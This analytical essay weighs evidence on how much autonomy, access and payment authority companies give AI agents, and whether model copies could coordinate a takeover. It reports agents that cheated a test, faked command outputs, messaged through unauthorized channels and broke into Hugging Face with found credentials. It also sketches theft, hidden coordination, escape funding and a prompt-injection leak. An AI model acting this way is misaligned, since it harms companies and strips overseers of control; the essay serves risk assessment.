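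Usage records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Another measure was reversibility, and 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

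Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Among the more autonomous uses, Anthropic found agents that monitor email for urgent business messages, send meeting reminders and trade cryptocurrency, though it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls. Customers' staff may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so human involvement could be higher than the estimated 73%.

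Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex. This is partly because a person can't practically approve hundreds of steps one by one. If companies give agents longer jobs as models improve, people will probably approve individual steps less often, even where nobody decides to trust the agents more.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who knew their subject got about twelve actions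 from each instruction, compared with about five for novices.

On these figures, people still choose the goal and leave the means to agents, so they delegate tasks while keeping control. However, the study excludes sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, where agents are most likely to be working alone. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

### Approval without reading

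By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for a programmer at a screen who can undo a bad edit, but a buyer at a pump maker can't interrupt an order that the supplier has already shipped.

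In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 21% for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files and 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. Programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote did only slightly better, with 61% still approving some actions without close review.

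Of the programmers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long each person had used agents. Programmers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more careless approval than their peers for six of the seven types of action. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because volunteers were describing their own habits and the researchers discarded well over half of the original submissions as unreliable, although people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

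An experiment supports the same conclusion, though it belongs to the second grade of evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 permission prompts (40%) for actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. In the first, randomized sample, participants who wrote rules for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group.

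Senior staff may be no stricter with agents. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a survey of chief data officers in which 72% said they would approve an agent's critical decision even if they couldn't review the reasoning behind it. Only 11% believed autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance.

Companies therefore give agents little autonomy formally, but agents have more in practice, and nobody has measured how much more. Many programmers are already in a similar position to the finance chief in the Friendlyface story.

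### AI developers use agents far more heavily

Agents do much more inside the companies that make them. Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents at once on its own work. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by CIO Influence, 58% of organizations estimated that they had between one and 100 agents. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one deployed product may run as many copies, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

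Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff stepped in during a Claude Code session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic believes its models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. It has a commercial interest in saying so, though its internal figures are consistent with the claim.

Long tasks still often need human supervision, even at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The people who intervened were among the best qualified in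 the world to do it, and a pump maker that gave an agent a purchasing project of the same length would have nobody comparable to step in.

Anthropic's own use of agents is the more relevant evidence for *AI 2027*, whose takeover begins inside the AI company OpenBrain. It gives little support to the slower stories, in which agents run most firms before anything goes wrong, because Anthropic's staff build the tools, write software that automatic tests can check, and can fix the model when it fails.

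### OpenBrain's revenue and the real figures

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026. For real developers, journalists mostly report run rates, which are the revenue of a recent month, or sometimes a few months, scaled up to a year. A company that earns $5 billion in September has a run rate of $60 billion, but if it earned only $1 billion in January, its revenue for the calendar year will be much lower.

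Sherwood News (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times (2026) put it at over $40 billion in mid-August 2026. Suppose it rose steadily from $20 billion at New Year to $40 billion in the middle of August and then stayed there. It would have averaged $30 billion for seven and a half months, and revenue for the year, in billions of dollars, would be

30 × 7.5/12 + 40 × 4.5/12 ≈ 34.

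That is almost exactly OpenBrain's income. At the end of September, Axios (2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion. If that is right, and the rate climbed steadily from mid-August and then held, the total comes to about $43 billion. OpenAI may not be the leader. Reuters (2026), citing one source, reported that Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic would bring in $27 billion between August and December.

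*AI 2027* got its leading developer's revenue about right, or slightly too low, which counts in its favour because many readers in 2025 would have found the number high. Revenue is a weaker guide to how many companies use agents, because OpenAI also sells subscriptions to individuals. The share of American firms with AI rose from 18% to 22% while OpenAI's revenue run rate at least doubled, so much of the growth probably comes from existing customers who use more. Michael Chui of McKinsey says that the amount of text companies process with AI has grown faster than the price of processing it has fallen, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their use.

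### Whether companies wait for proof of reliability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and computers, will spread only as fast as organizations can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, an organization gives a system consequential power only after it has proved reliable when less was at stake. This is a general reason to doubt that agents will get the authority they have in these stories. An agent that badly misunderstands what people want would fail at smaller tasks, such as ordering bearings, long before anyone let it run a factory.

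The teams Pan and colleagues studied often deploy agents to their own employees first, where errors do less harm and an expert is nearby. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

Individual users are less systematic than this account requires. Wu and colleagues found that differences between types of programming work explained only about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents, while differences between people explained about 28%. The remaining variation could reflect judgements about particular tasks, or noise. If people matched autonomy to the stakes, the type of work should matter much more. Even if an organization has a sensible policy for each level of risk, the autonomy its agents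 get may still depend on how trusting each user is.

Defenders of the takeover stories can argue that competition will cut this trial period short. So far companies seem willing to give up some efficiency for caution, since they keep agents to short chains of steps. Competition should weaken caution most where failures take a long time to appear. In insurance, for example, Pan and colleagues note that a team may learn of an agent's mistake only through later financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. A careless insurer could therefore seem efficient for a year or two.

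The other answer is that a record of good behaviour can't expose an agent that behaves well in order to be trusted. Suppose the pump maker checks 300 of its agent's orders and finds no mistakes. An agent that got 1% of orders wrong would manage this with a probability of only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the company can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. That is good evidence about competence. But an honest, competent agent and a scheming, competent one would both place 300 correct orders. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of scheming and a 95% chance of honesty, it should still think so afterwards. More orders of the same size would not change this.

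Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers should test for before and after release. It is an open question whether such tests can work against a capable AI that schemes, and their argument about reliability doesn't settle it. The argument does show that companies will probably give agents authority slowly, which gives researchers time to improve the tests.

A company can also keep some limits in place however good an agent's record is. Many firms require two signatures on large payments, even when the employee making them has been honest for thirty years. The pump maker could let its agent's €2,000 limit rise with experience and still require the finance director to sign anything above €25,000. If she reads what she signs, that requirement would protect the company from an agent that schemes as well as from one that makes mistakes.

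Companies also have to rebuild their trust in an agent when its model changes. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running because new versions break their workflows, so these teams at least notice when a new model behaves differently.

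## What credentials, tool connections and payment authority give an agent

The pump maker's purchasing agent can order bearings only because the stock database, the mailbox and the ordering system accept its requests. A buyer can delegate her own access to the agent, or the IT department can give the agent its own identity, called a service account. If the agent works through the buyer's account, the ordering system records that the buyer placed the order. If it works through a service account, the record names the agent, and the company can switch that account off without locking the buyer out.

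*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes that in both cases the agent's authority is fixed when that authority is issued, and that the agent's planning component can't see how much authority the agent holds. The planning component therefore can't favor the plan that needs the fewest permissions.

### Scope and expiry

In a well-run system, the company's login system gives the agent a token instead of a password. A token is a string of characters that other systems accept as proof of permission. Its scope sets which operations it allows, and its expiry sets when it stops working. If a thief copies the purchasing agent's one-hour token for reading stock levels, the thief can read them until the hour is up but can't order anything. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which the agent's software can exchange for a new token without anyone's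 approval. Access then continues until the refresh token expires or someone cancels it.

Agents increasingly reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers the agent a list of operations it can perform on another system, such as a stock database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which build on OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. A server that follows these rules must refuse expired tokens and tokens issued for a different server, so a bank's server would reject a token for the stock database. The agent's software should request only the permissions (scopes) it needs.

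Two features of the rules weaken these limits. Authorization is optional, so a server can comply with MCP and still let anyone connect. And if an agent needs more access during a task, its software should request the new scopes together with those it already has. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but its access tends to grow over a long task. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects refresh tokens and added permissions to matter more as agents keep working long after a person has started them. He also thinks companies can handle most of this with their existing identity systems.

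Parkinson and colleagues show how an agent can end up with a broad access token. A programmer uses an older type of token to connect a coding agent to GitHub, where companies store their code in repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the programmer can open. To summarize the open problems in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. A narrower token would be enough for that job, but later tasks might involve repairing code or working in another repository, so issuing one broad token saves the programmer many interruptions.

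An outsider can exploit an agent's surplus access. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attack required an agent that had access to private information, read text from outsiders and had a way to send information out. The pump maker's IT department gave its purchasing agent all three by letting it read old contracts, receive suppliers' emails and reply to them, each of which seemed reasonable at the time.

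Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for extra authority, with a price that rises as it gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the agent already has *k* of the three properties above, the multiplier is

1 / (1 − *k*/3),

which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system refuses the third at any price. Under this rule the pump maker would have to divide the job, perhaps by having one agent extract prices and dates from suppliers' emails and another place the orders. The proposal is untested, and an agent that doesn't care about its budget would simply spend it. The refusal would still hold, because a separate program enforces it.

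### How much access agents have in practice

Independent counts of how many corporate agents hold broad or long-lived access are hard to find. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the US standards agency, describes the common faults: people share their own passwords with agents, developers give agents keys that never expire, and companies run agents under ordinary user accounts. The post draws on public comments and conversations with the industry but gives no percentages. In related work, researchers have measured how well public MCP servers control access and how many unneeded permissions ordinary software holds.

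In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. They tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. Strict corporate access controls kept them from testing 316 others, so the best-protected companies are probably missing from that result.

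*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse result, with 380 of 414 audited servers lacking OAuth. Some of these servers used fixed tokens that were predictable or blank. The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers were able to audit different servers. Both studies show how easily an outsider could get in, but they offer much less evidence about what a company's own agents may do once inside. Neither covers servers on private company networks.

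Evidence on surplus permissions comes from older kinds of software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions developers had granted to 789 cloud applications with the ones the code needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The mean was 683 granted and 2.4 needed, mostly because some developers use wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions at once. Parkinson and colleagues cite another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more authority than they needed. They also cite a vendor's finding that the accounts it analysed used 1% of their permissions, but this figure deserves less trust because vendors gain from alarming results.

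Companies will probably do no better with agents, whose needs are harder to predict. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues put basic questions to the industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*: how to set minimal permissions for an agent when nobody can fully foresee its actions, and how to issue and withdraw its keys. The project's web page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the replies and still lists a draft project description as a future step.

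Surplus permissions do harm mainly when an agent uses them, and some agents often do. Parkinson and colleagues describe a test with 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases. This is second-grade evidence, and it doesn't suggest a desire for power, since the stronger tool may have been more convenient. But it does mean that an agent's use of a powerful tool would not stand out as a warning sign.

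The tools have also become more powerful. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, classified 177,436 publicly available MCP tools. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. The download counts may mostly reflect developers trying things out, and Stein can't see how often agents call the tools. In the highest-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle lesser tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions.

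### Who authorizes an agent's payment

The pump maker's agent has authority to order, which is not quite the same as authority to pay. Normally the supplier delivers the bearings and sends an invoice, and the accounts department checks the invoice against the order and the delivery note before paying. New payment schemes let an agent order and pay in one step. The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure logins.

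As Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains it, the user signs two digital records called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay and how much. Both start out open, meaning they contain limits but no particular purchase. When the agent has settled on a basket of goods, the mandates close and record the exact amount. The user approves this final step if she is present. Otherwise, the agent can approve it within the limits she signed earlier.

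The pump maker's buyer might sign an open mandate for bearings of a certain type, from approved suppliers, at up to €2,000 an order. The agent finds a price of €1,800 and closes the mandate. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, provides proof that the buyer signed by tying her authorization to a cryptographic key. The supplier, the card network and the bank can each check the parts that concern them. An agent that tried to spend €20,000 would have no valid mandate to show them.

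The scheme proves only that a purchase was within the limits, not that the company needed it. An agent that splits a large purchase into smaller orders would pass every check unless the buyer had also capped total spending. A busy buyer may also sign a generous mandate to avoid having to sign another the next week.

Version 0.2 of AP2 was the first to support payments without a person present. Lumar's *AP2*, a vendor's documentation page, rated adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026. According to Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that is developing the specifications. Card networks and banks have long refused suspicious payments and are unlikely to stop. Stein does see a trend towards tools that let agents pay in cryptocurrency, where regulators have less oversight and payments are harder to reverse, so such tools would be much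 more useful to a thief than a company card.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

The best real example of one tool connection giving access to many companies' data dates from August 2025. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Human attackers obtained those tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the breach, reports that the attackers used them to export data from numerous companies between about 8 and 18 August.

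Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though the attackers may not have taken data from all of them. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number in the hundreds.

The tokens let the attackers read records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched these records for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Customers too often include such credentials in support requests. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens' scope limited the attackers to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so they could not read the rest of each company's mail.

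On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active access and refresh token for Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Google confirmed the email theft on 28 August, cancelled the tokens involved and switched off the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. It advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

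A central decision therefore cut off access to hundreds of companies' systems at once, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about withdrawing agents. But it couldn't recover the exported data, and any password the attackers had found in it kept working until the company concerned changed it. Each of the hundreds of companies had to search its own records for secrets.

The breach is strong evidence that companies routinely give one supplier's product so much access that compromising it puts them all at risk. It is more limited as evidence about AI. Google's account doesn't suggest that the chat agent decided anything or helped the attackers, who would have done as well with tokens from an ordinary calendar app. The breach also doesn't show whether agents would want to misuse their access, or whether copies in 700 companies would act together, since a single group of people did the coordinating.

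An agent's reach also depends on who holds the token. If the connector keeps it and accepts only named requests, the agent can misuse those requests but can't copy the token and use it elsewhere. The attackers obtained the actual tokens, and an agent could do the same if someone had left credentials in a settings file or a log, which NIST describes as common. Otherwise, a misaligned agent at one customer has far less reach than someone who controls the supplier.

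### What the money would amount to

Suppose that 5,000 companies each let an agent spend $10,000 a day, that every agent is a copy of the same model, and that all of them start diverting the money on the same morning. If nobody objects, they take

5,000 × $10,000 = $50 million a day.

A developer with a run rate of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's in August 2026, takes in about $110 million a day without any theft, which is more than twice this amount. The $10,000 limit is also generous. The pump maker's agent may spend €30,000 a month, or about €1,000 a day, so 5,000 companies like it would yield €5 million a day.

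"If nobody objects" is the weakest part of the example. Say that each company has only a one in a thousand chance of noticing on the first day, independently of the others. The chance that none of them notices is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. One complaint wouldn't stop the theft everywhere, but it could prompt the developer to check other customers and the banks to freeze payments. The agents also need someone to pay. Overpaying an approved bearing supplier makes the supplier richer, and the pump maker's agent can't change a supplier's bank details or add a new one.

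The comparison with the developer is imperfect because the developer has already committed most of its income to salaries and computing, while stolen money would be free to spend. Small sums can also matter in some plots. Sable, the escaped model in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, runs on 2,000 processors. At an invented price of $3 an hour each, renting them costs $144,000 a day, which fifteen of the 5,000 companies could cover. Customers' money could finance an escape if a cloud provider agrees to rent out the processors and the payments continue.

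It would not pay for much more than that. No purchasing budget could buy control of the developer. That control would let an AI replace the model behind every customer's agent and shape the next model.

### Information, code and advice

Companies also guard money more carefully than anything else. They have dealt with dishonest clerks for centuries, and they relied on second signatures, yearly audits and the bank's own checks long before AI. An agent's other kinds of access may be more useful to it and face weaker checks.

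| Lever | What the agent needs | Ordinary checks | What remains after the company cancels its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Payment authority and a payee it controls | Spending limits, two signatures, bank checks, audit, courts | Money that nobody recovers |
| Information | Permission to read | Export limits, access logs, confidentiality contracts | Every copy that has already left |
| Code changes | Permission to alter software | Review by a second person, tests, gradual release | The altered code, until someone finds it |
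| Advice | A person who listens | Second opinions, board votes, directors' legal duties | Decisions people have already made |
| Control of the developer | Access to training or to model releases | The developer's own security and review, regulators | Altered models, until the developer replaces them |

Companies grant permission to read more freely than permission to spend, because reading changes nothing. The Drift attackers needed little more than read access. Information can also lead to other kinds of access, as when a support record contains the key to a cloud account. If a supplier leaks the pump maker's contract prices, the pump maker can sue. A court may award damages or order the supplier to delete its copies, but it can't make a competitor forget the prices. Still, most of what companies store is routine, and an agent that had read every purchasing contract in Europe would negotiate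 very well but have no obvious way to govern anyone.

Changes to code are more worrying because an altered program keeps running after the company has cancelled the agent's token, and a change to a component that thousands of companies share can affect them all without access to any of their accounts. Agents also have the most practice with software work, which accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's data and 90% of server downloads. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so agents are helping to write the connectors that determine what other agents can do.

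Many software teams also require a second person to approve each code change. A careful reviewer might catch an agent that quietly widened its own permissions. But many programmers already approve agents' actions without close review, and a harmful change can look like an ordinary mistake, such as the missing safety check in the AI Futures Project's hospital story. Companies also test new software and often try it on a few machines before the rest. These steps catch faults that show up quickly but are much less likely to catch one set to trigger on a particular date. A company can restore an older version once it knows what to look for, so changing code is an effective way for an agent to cause damage but a less effective way to keep control afterwards.

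An agent needs no special permission to give advice. If the pump maker's agent can't spend more than €2,000 but can persuade the finance director to sign a €200,000 contract, the limit does little to restrict it. The conversation wouldn't appear as a violation in any system log, and the contract would stand even if the company cancelled the agent's token. Agent-5 gains most of its power over governments by advising them.

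People can refuse an agent's advice. A finance director considering a contract can ask a colleague, get a rival quote or wait a month, and she has reason to be careful because the board, and perhaps a court, will hold her responsible for the contract whatever the agent told her. These checks are much weaker if her colleague, the rival supplier and the company's lawyer all consult copies of the same model.

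## Whether copies in different companies would act together

To steal $50 million a day, 5,000 purchasing agents in 5,000 companies would all have to start diverting money on the same morning. Takeover stories often explain this coordination by noting that the agents are copies of one model. But copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same aims, and even if they do, they may be unable to carry out a plan together.

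A pump maker's purchasing agent and its bearing supplier's sales agent may well have the same weights. One has instructions to get the price down and the other to keep it up, so if both do their jobs, they are opponents. They would share an aim only if training gave every copy one that no customer's instructions override, such as gaining influence. Even then, each copy might want the same thing only for itself, like two applicants for one job. An agent that cares about its own rating, for example, gains nothing when a copy in another company gets a good one. Even two copies with a common aim may have no way to contact each other, no reason to trust each other, or no way to agree on when to begin.

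### What two customers' agents have in common

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen, each with its own task and memory. They argue that an AI's objectives come from its training, standing instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories. A group of copies may therefore have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture.

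| | Two agents in one company | Two customers using the same model | Customers of different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Often the same | The same, if both use the same version | Different |
| Training | Often the same | The same, unless a customer adds its own | Different, with much public text in common |
| Instructions | From one employer | From two employers, who may be rivals | From two employers, who may be rivals |
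| Memory and data | Partly shared | Separate | Separate |
| Ways to make contact | Shared folders, mailboxes and software | Business emails and the public internet | Business emails and the public internet |

Customers also influence how much risk an agent takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from off-the-shelf tools whose attitude the developer sets. This matters in Christiano's imagined revolt, where a system gains 10 if a takeover succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, so joining pays when the chance *p* that enough others join is above one third. A cautious customer's agent might count losses double. For that agent, joining is worth

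10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A crisis that raised every agent's estimate to 40% would move the first kind of agent and leave the cautious ones at work. If the developer sets one attitude for everyone, they all move together.

A few developers supply most of the models. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a venture capital firm with a large stake in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some doubt, though the broad picture of three dominant suppliers is plausible. If each company bought from only one developer, the chance that two companies, picked in proportion to their spending, had the same supplier would be about

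0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28.

Most pairs of companies would then have agents from different developers. A very large number of companies could still use one developer's models, but some keep older versions.

### Acting together with and without messages

Agents that plan together by sending messages need a channel they can all reach. They also need a way to recognize one another, and some confidence that nobody they approach will tell a human. The pump maker's agent could hide a proposal in an order for bearings. The supplier's agent would have to notice it, believe it and keep quiet, and so would the agents in thousands of other firms. Suppose that each agent that receives the proposal has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that 200 recruits all stay silent is

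0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. Copies of one model might not be independent, though. If they reason alike, perhaps all 200 would report the proposal or none would, and the company would lose the protection that large numbers normally give it.

The fictional systems avoid most of this difficulty because Sable arranges the cooperation before its copies go to separate companies, and Agent-5's copies share a memory.

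Copies might also act together without communicating. A copy could reason that the others think as it does, so most of them will make the same choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. A copy in Christiano's revolt could raise its estimate of *p* just by noticing that it was inclined to join. But it would have to work out how much of that inclination came from the weights all copies share and how much from its own instructions and recent work. The agent at the pump maker may have just had three orders rejected, while the one at a dental practice has had little to do all week.

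They would also need a common signal that every copy can observe and interprets in the same way. A stock market crash is visible to most of them, but it isn't obvious when a bad day becomes a crash. Say that each of 5,000 copies has one chance in 100,000 per day of wrongly deciding that the moment has come. On average

5,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.05

copies will act each day, so one will give itself away about every twenty days. A calendar date is a clearer signal, but then the copies have to pick the same date without asking each other. Shared weights could help with that. People who have to meet in a strange city without arranging a place often choose the same landmark, and copies of one model would probably agree more often than people do.

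Pricing experiments show that agents can coordinate without messaging each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. This is limited evidence about a revolt, which would be much harder to coordinate. The sellers could see each other's past prices and adjust over many rounds, whereas agents planning to seize power would have no chance to rehearse. Since wording mattered so much, companies that write their own instructions might unintentionally weaken such coordination.

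### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on agents that do communicate comes from a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 of its agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised parts of both companies' systems. OpenAI's longer technical report calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization.

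*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

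In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a short piece of data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

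Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a note where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task. But they didn't just hand it in, because they believed the scoring program would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They spent several days trying to get around this check, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

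An agent with a large computing budget took over much of the organizing on 9 July and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. Agents set up personal mailboxes, and announced holds and vetoes to avoid overwriting each other's work. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs. When one of them tried a risky procedure and stopped responding, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

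The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Agents were looking there for data that would show how the scoring program worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials. Early the next morning it extracted data from one of the company's servers, and another agent soon confirmed the method on the board. The share of agents on the board who took part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

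In the early hours of 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all the main attack coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another, on ethical grounds, avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. In about 7% of the records, agents had faked the output of commands, apparently in small tests of a way to fool the scoring program.

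The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the agents wanted to pass a test, and nothing in either report suggests that they wanted power for its own sake.

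These details are less certain than the basic facts. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model available to customers, to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the model's analysis contained errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### How good the cooperation was

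About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of two different models therefore cooperated, though both models came from the same developer.

The agents shared a narrow aim. Each was trying to get its own task to pass, and a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped all of them. That aim can't fully explain their cooperation, because agents also worked on things that didn't help their own task, and the investigators saw no sign of free-riding. But agents that accepted a sacrifice often gave up less than it seems. Several expected the scoring program to disqualify them anyway, and one called its sacrifice rational for that reason.

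Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents also learned to use improvised channels and earned rewards for it. The agents may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. If so, they were acting more from misplaced obedience than from solidarity, and a human who had found the board might have been able to direct them too.

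Some of the behaviour supports the idea that copies reason alike. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. Agents also understood very terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context, perhaps because they were similar models with similar tasks. Similar reasoning led them to look in the same places, but they still needed messages to agree on what to do. They joined the attack when they did, for example, because of news on the board.

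Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems coordinate better than humans and move much faster. The July agents were fast, and they divided up work more readily than most groups of strangers would, but it is less clear that they coordinated better than people. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote other agents' files or announced patterns in system resets that soon proved wrong. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period the investigators studied.

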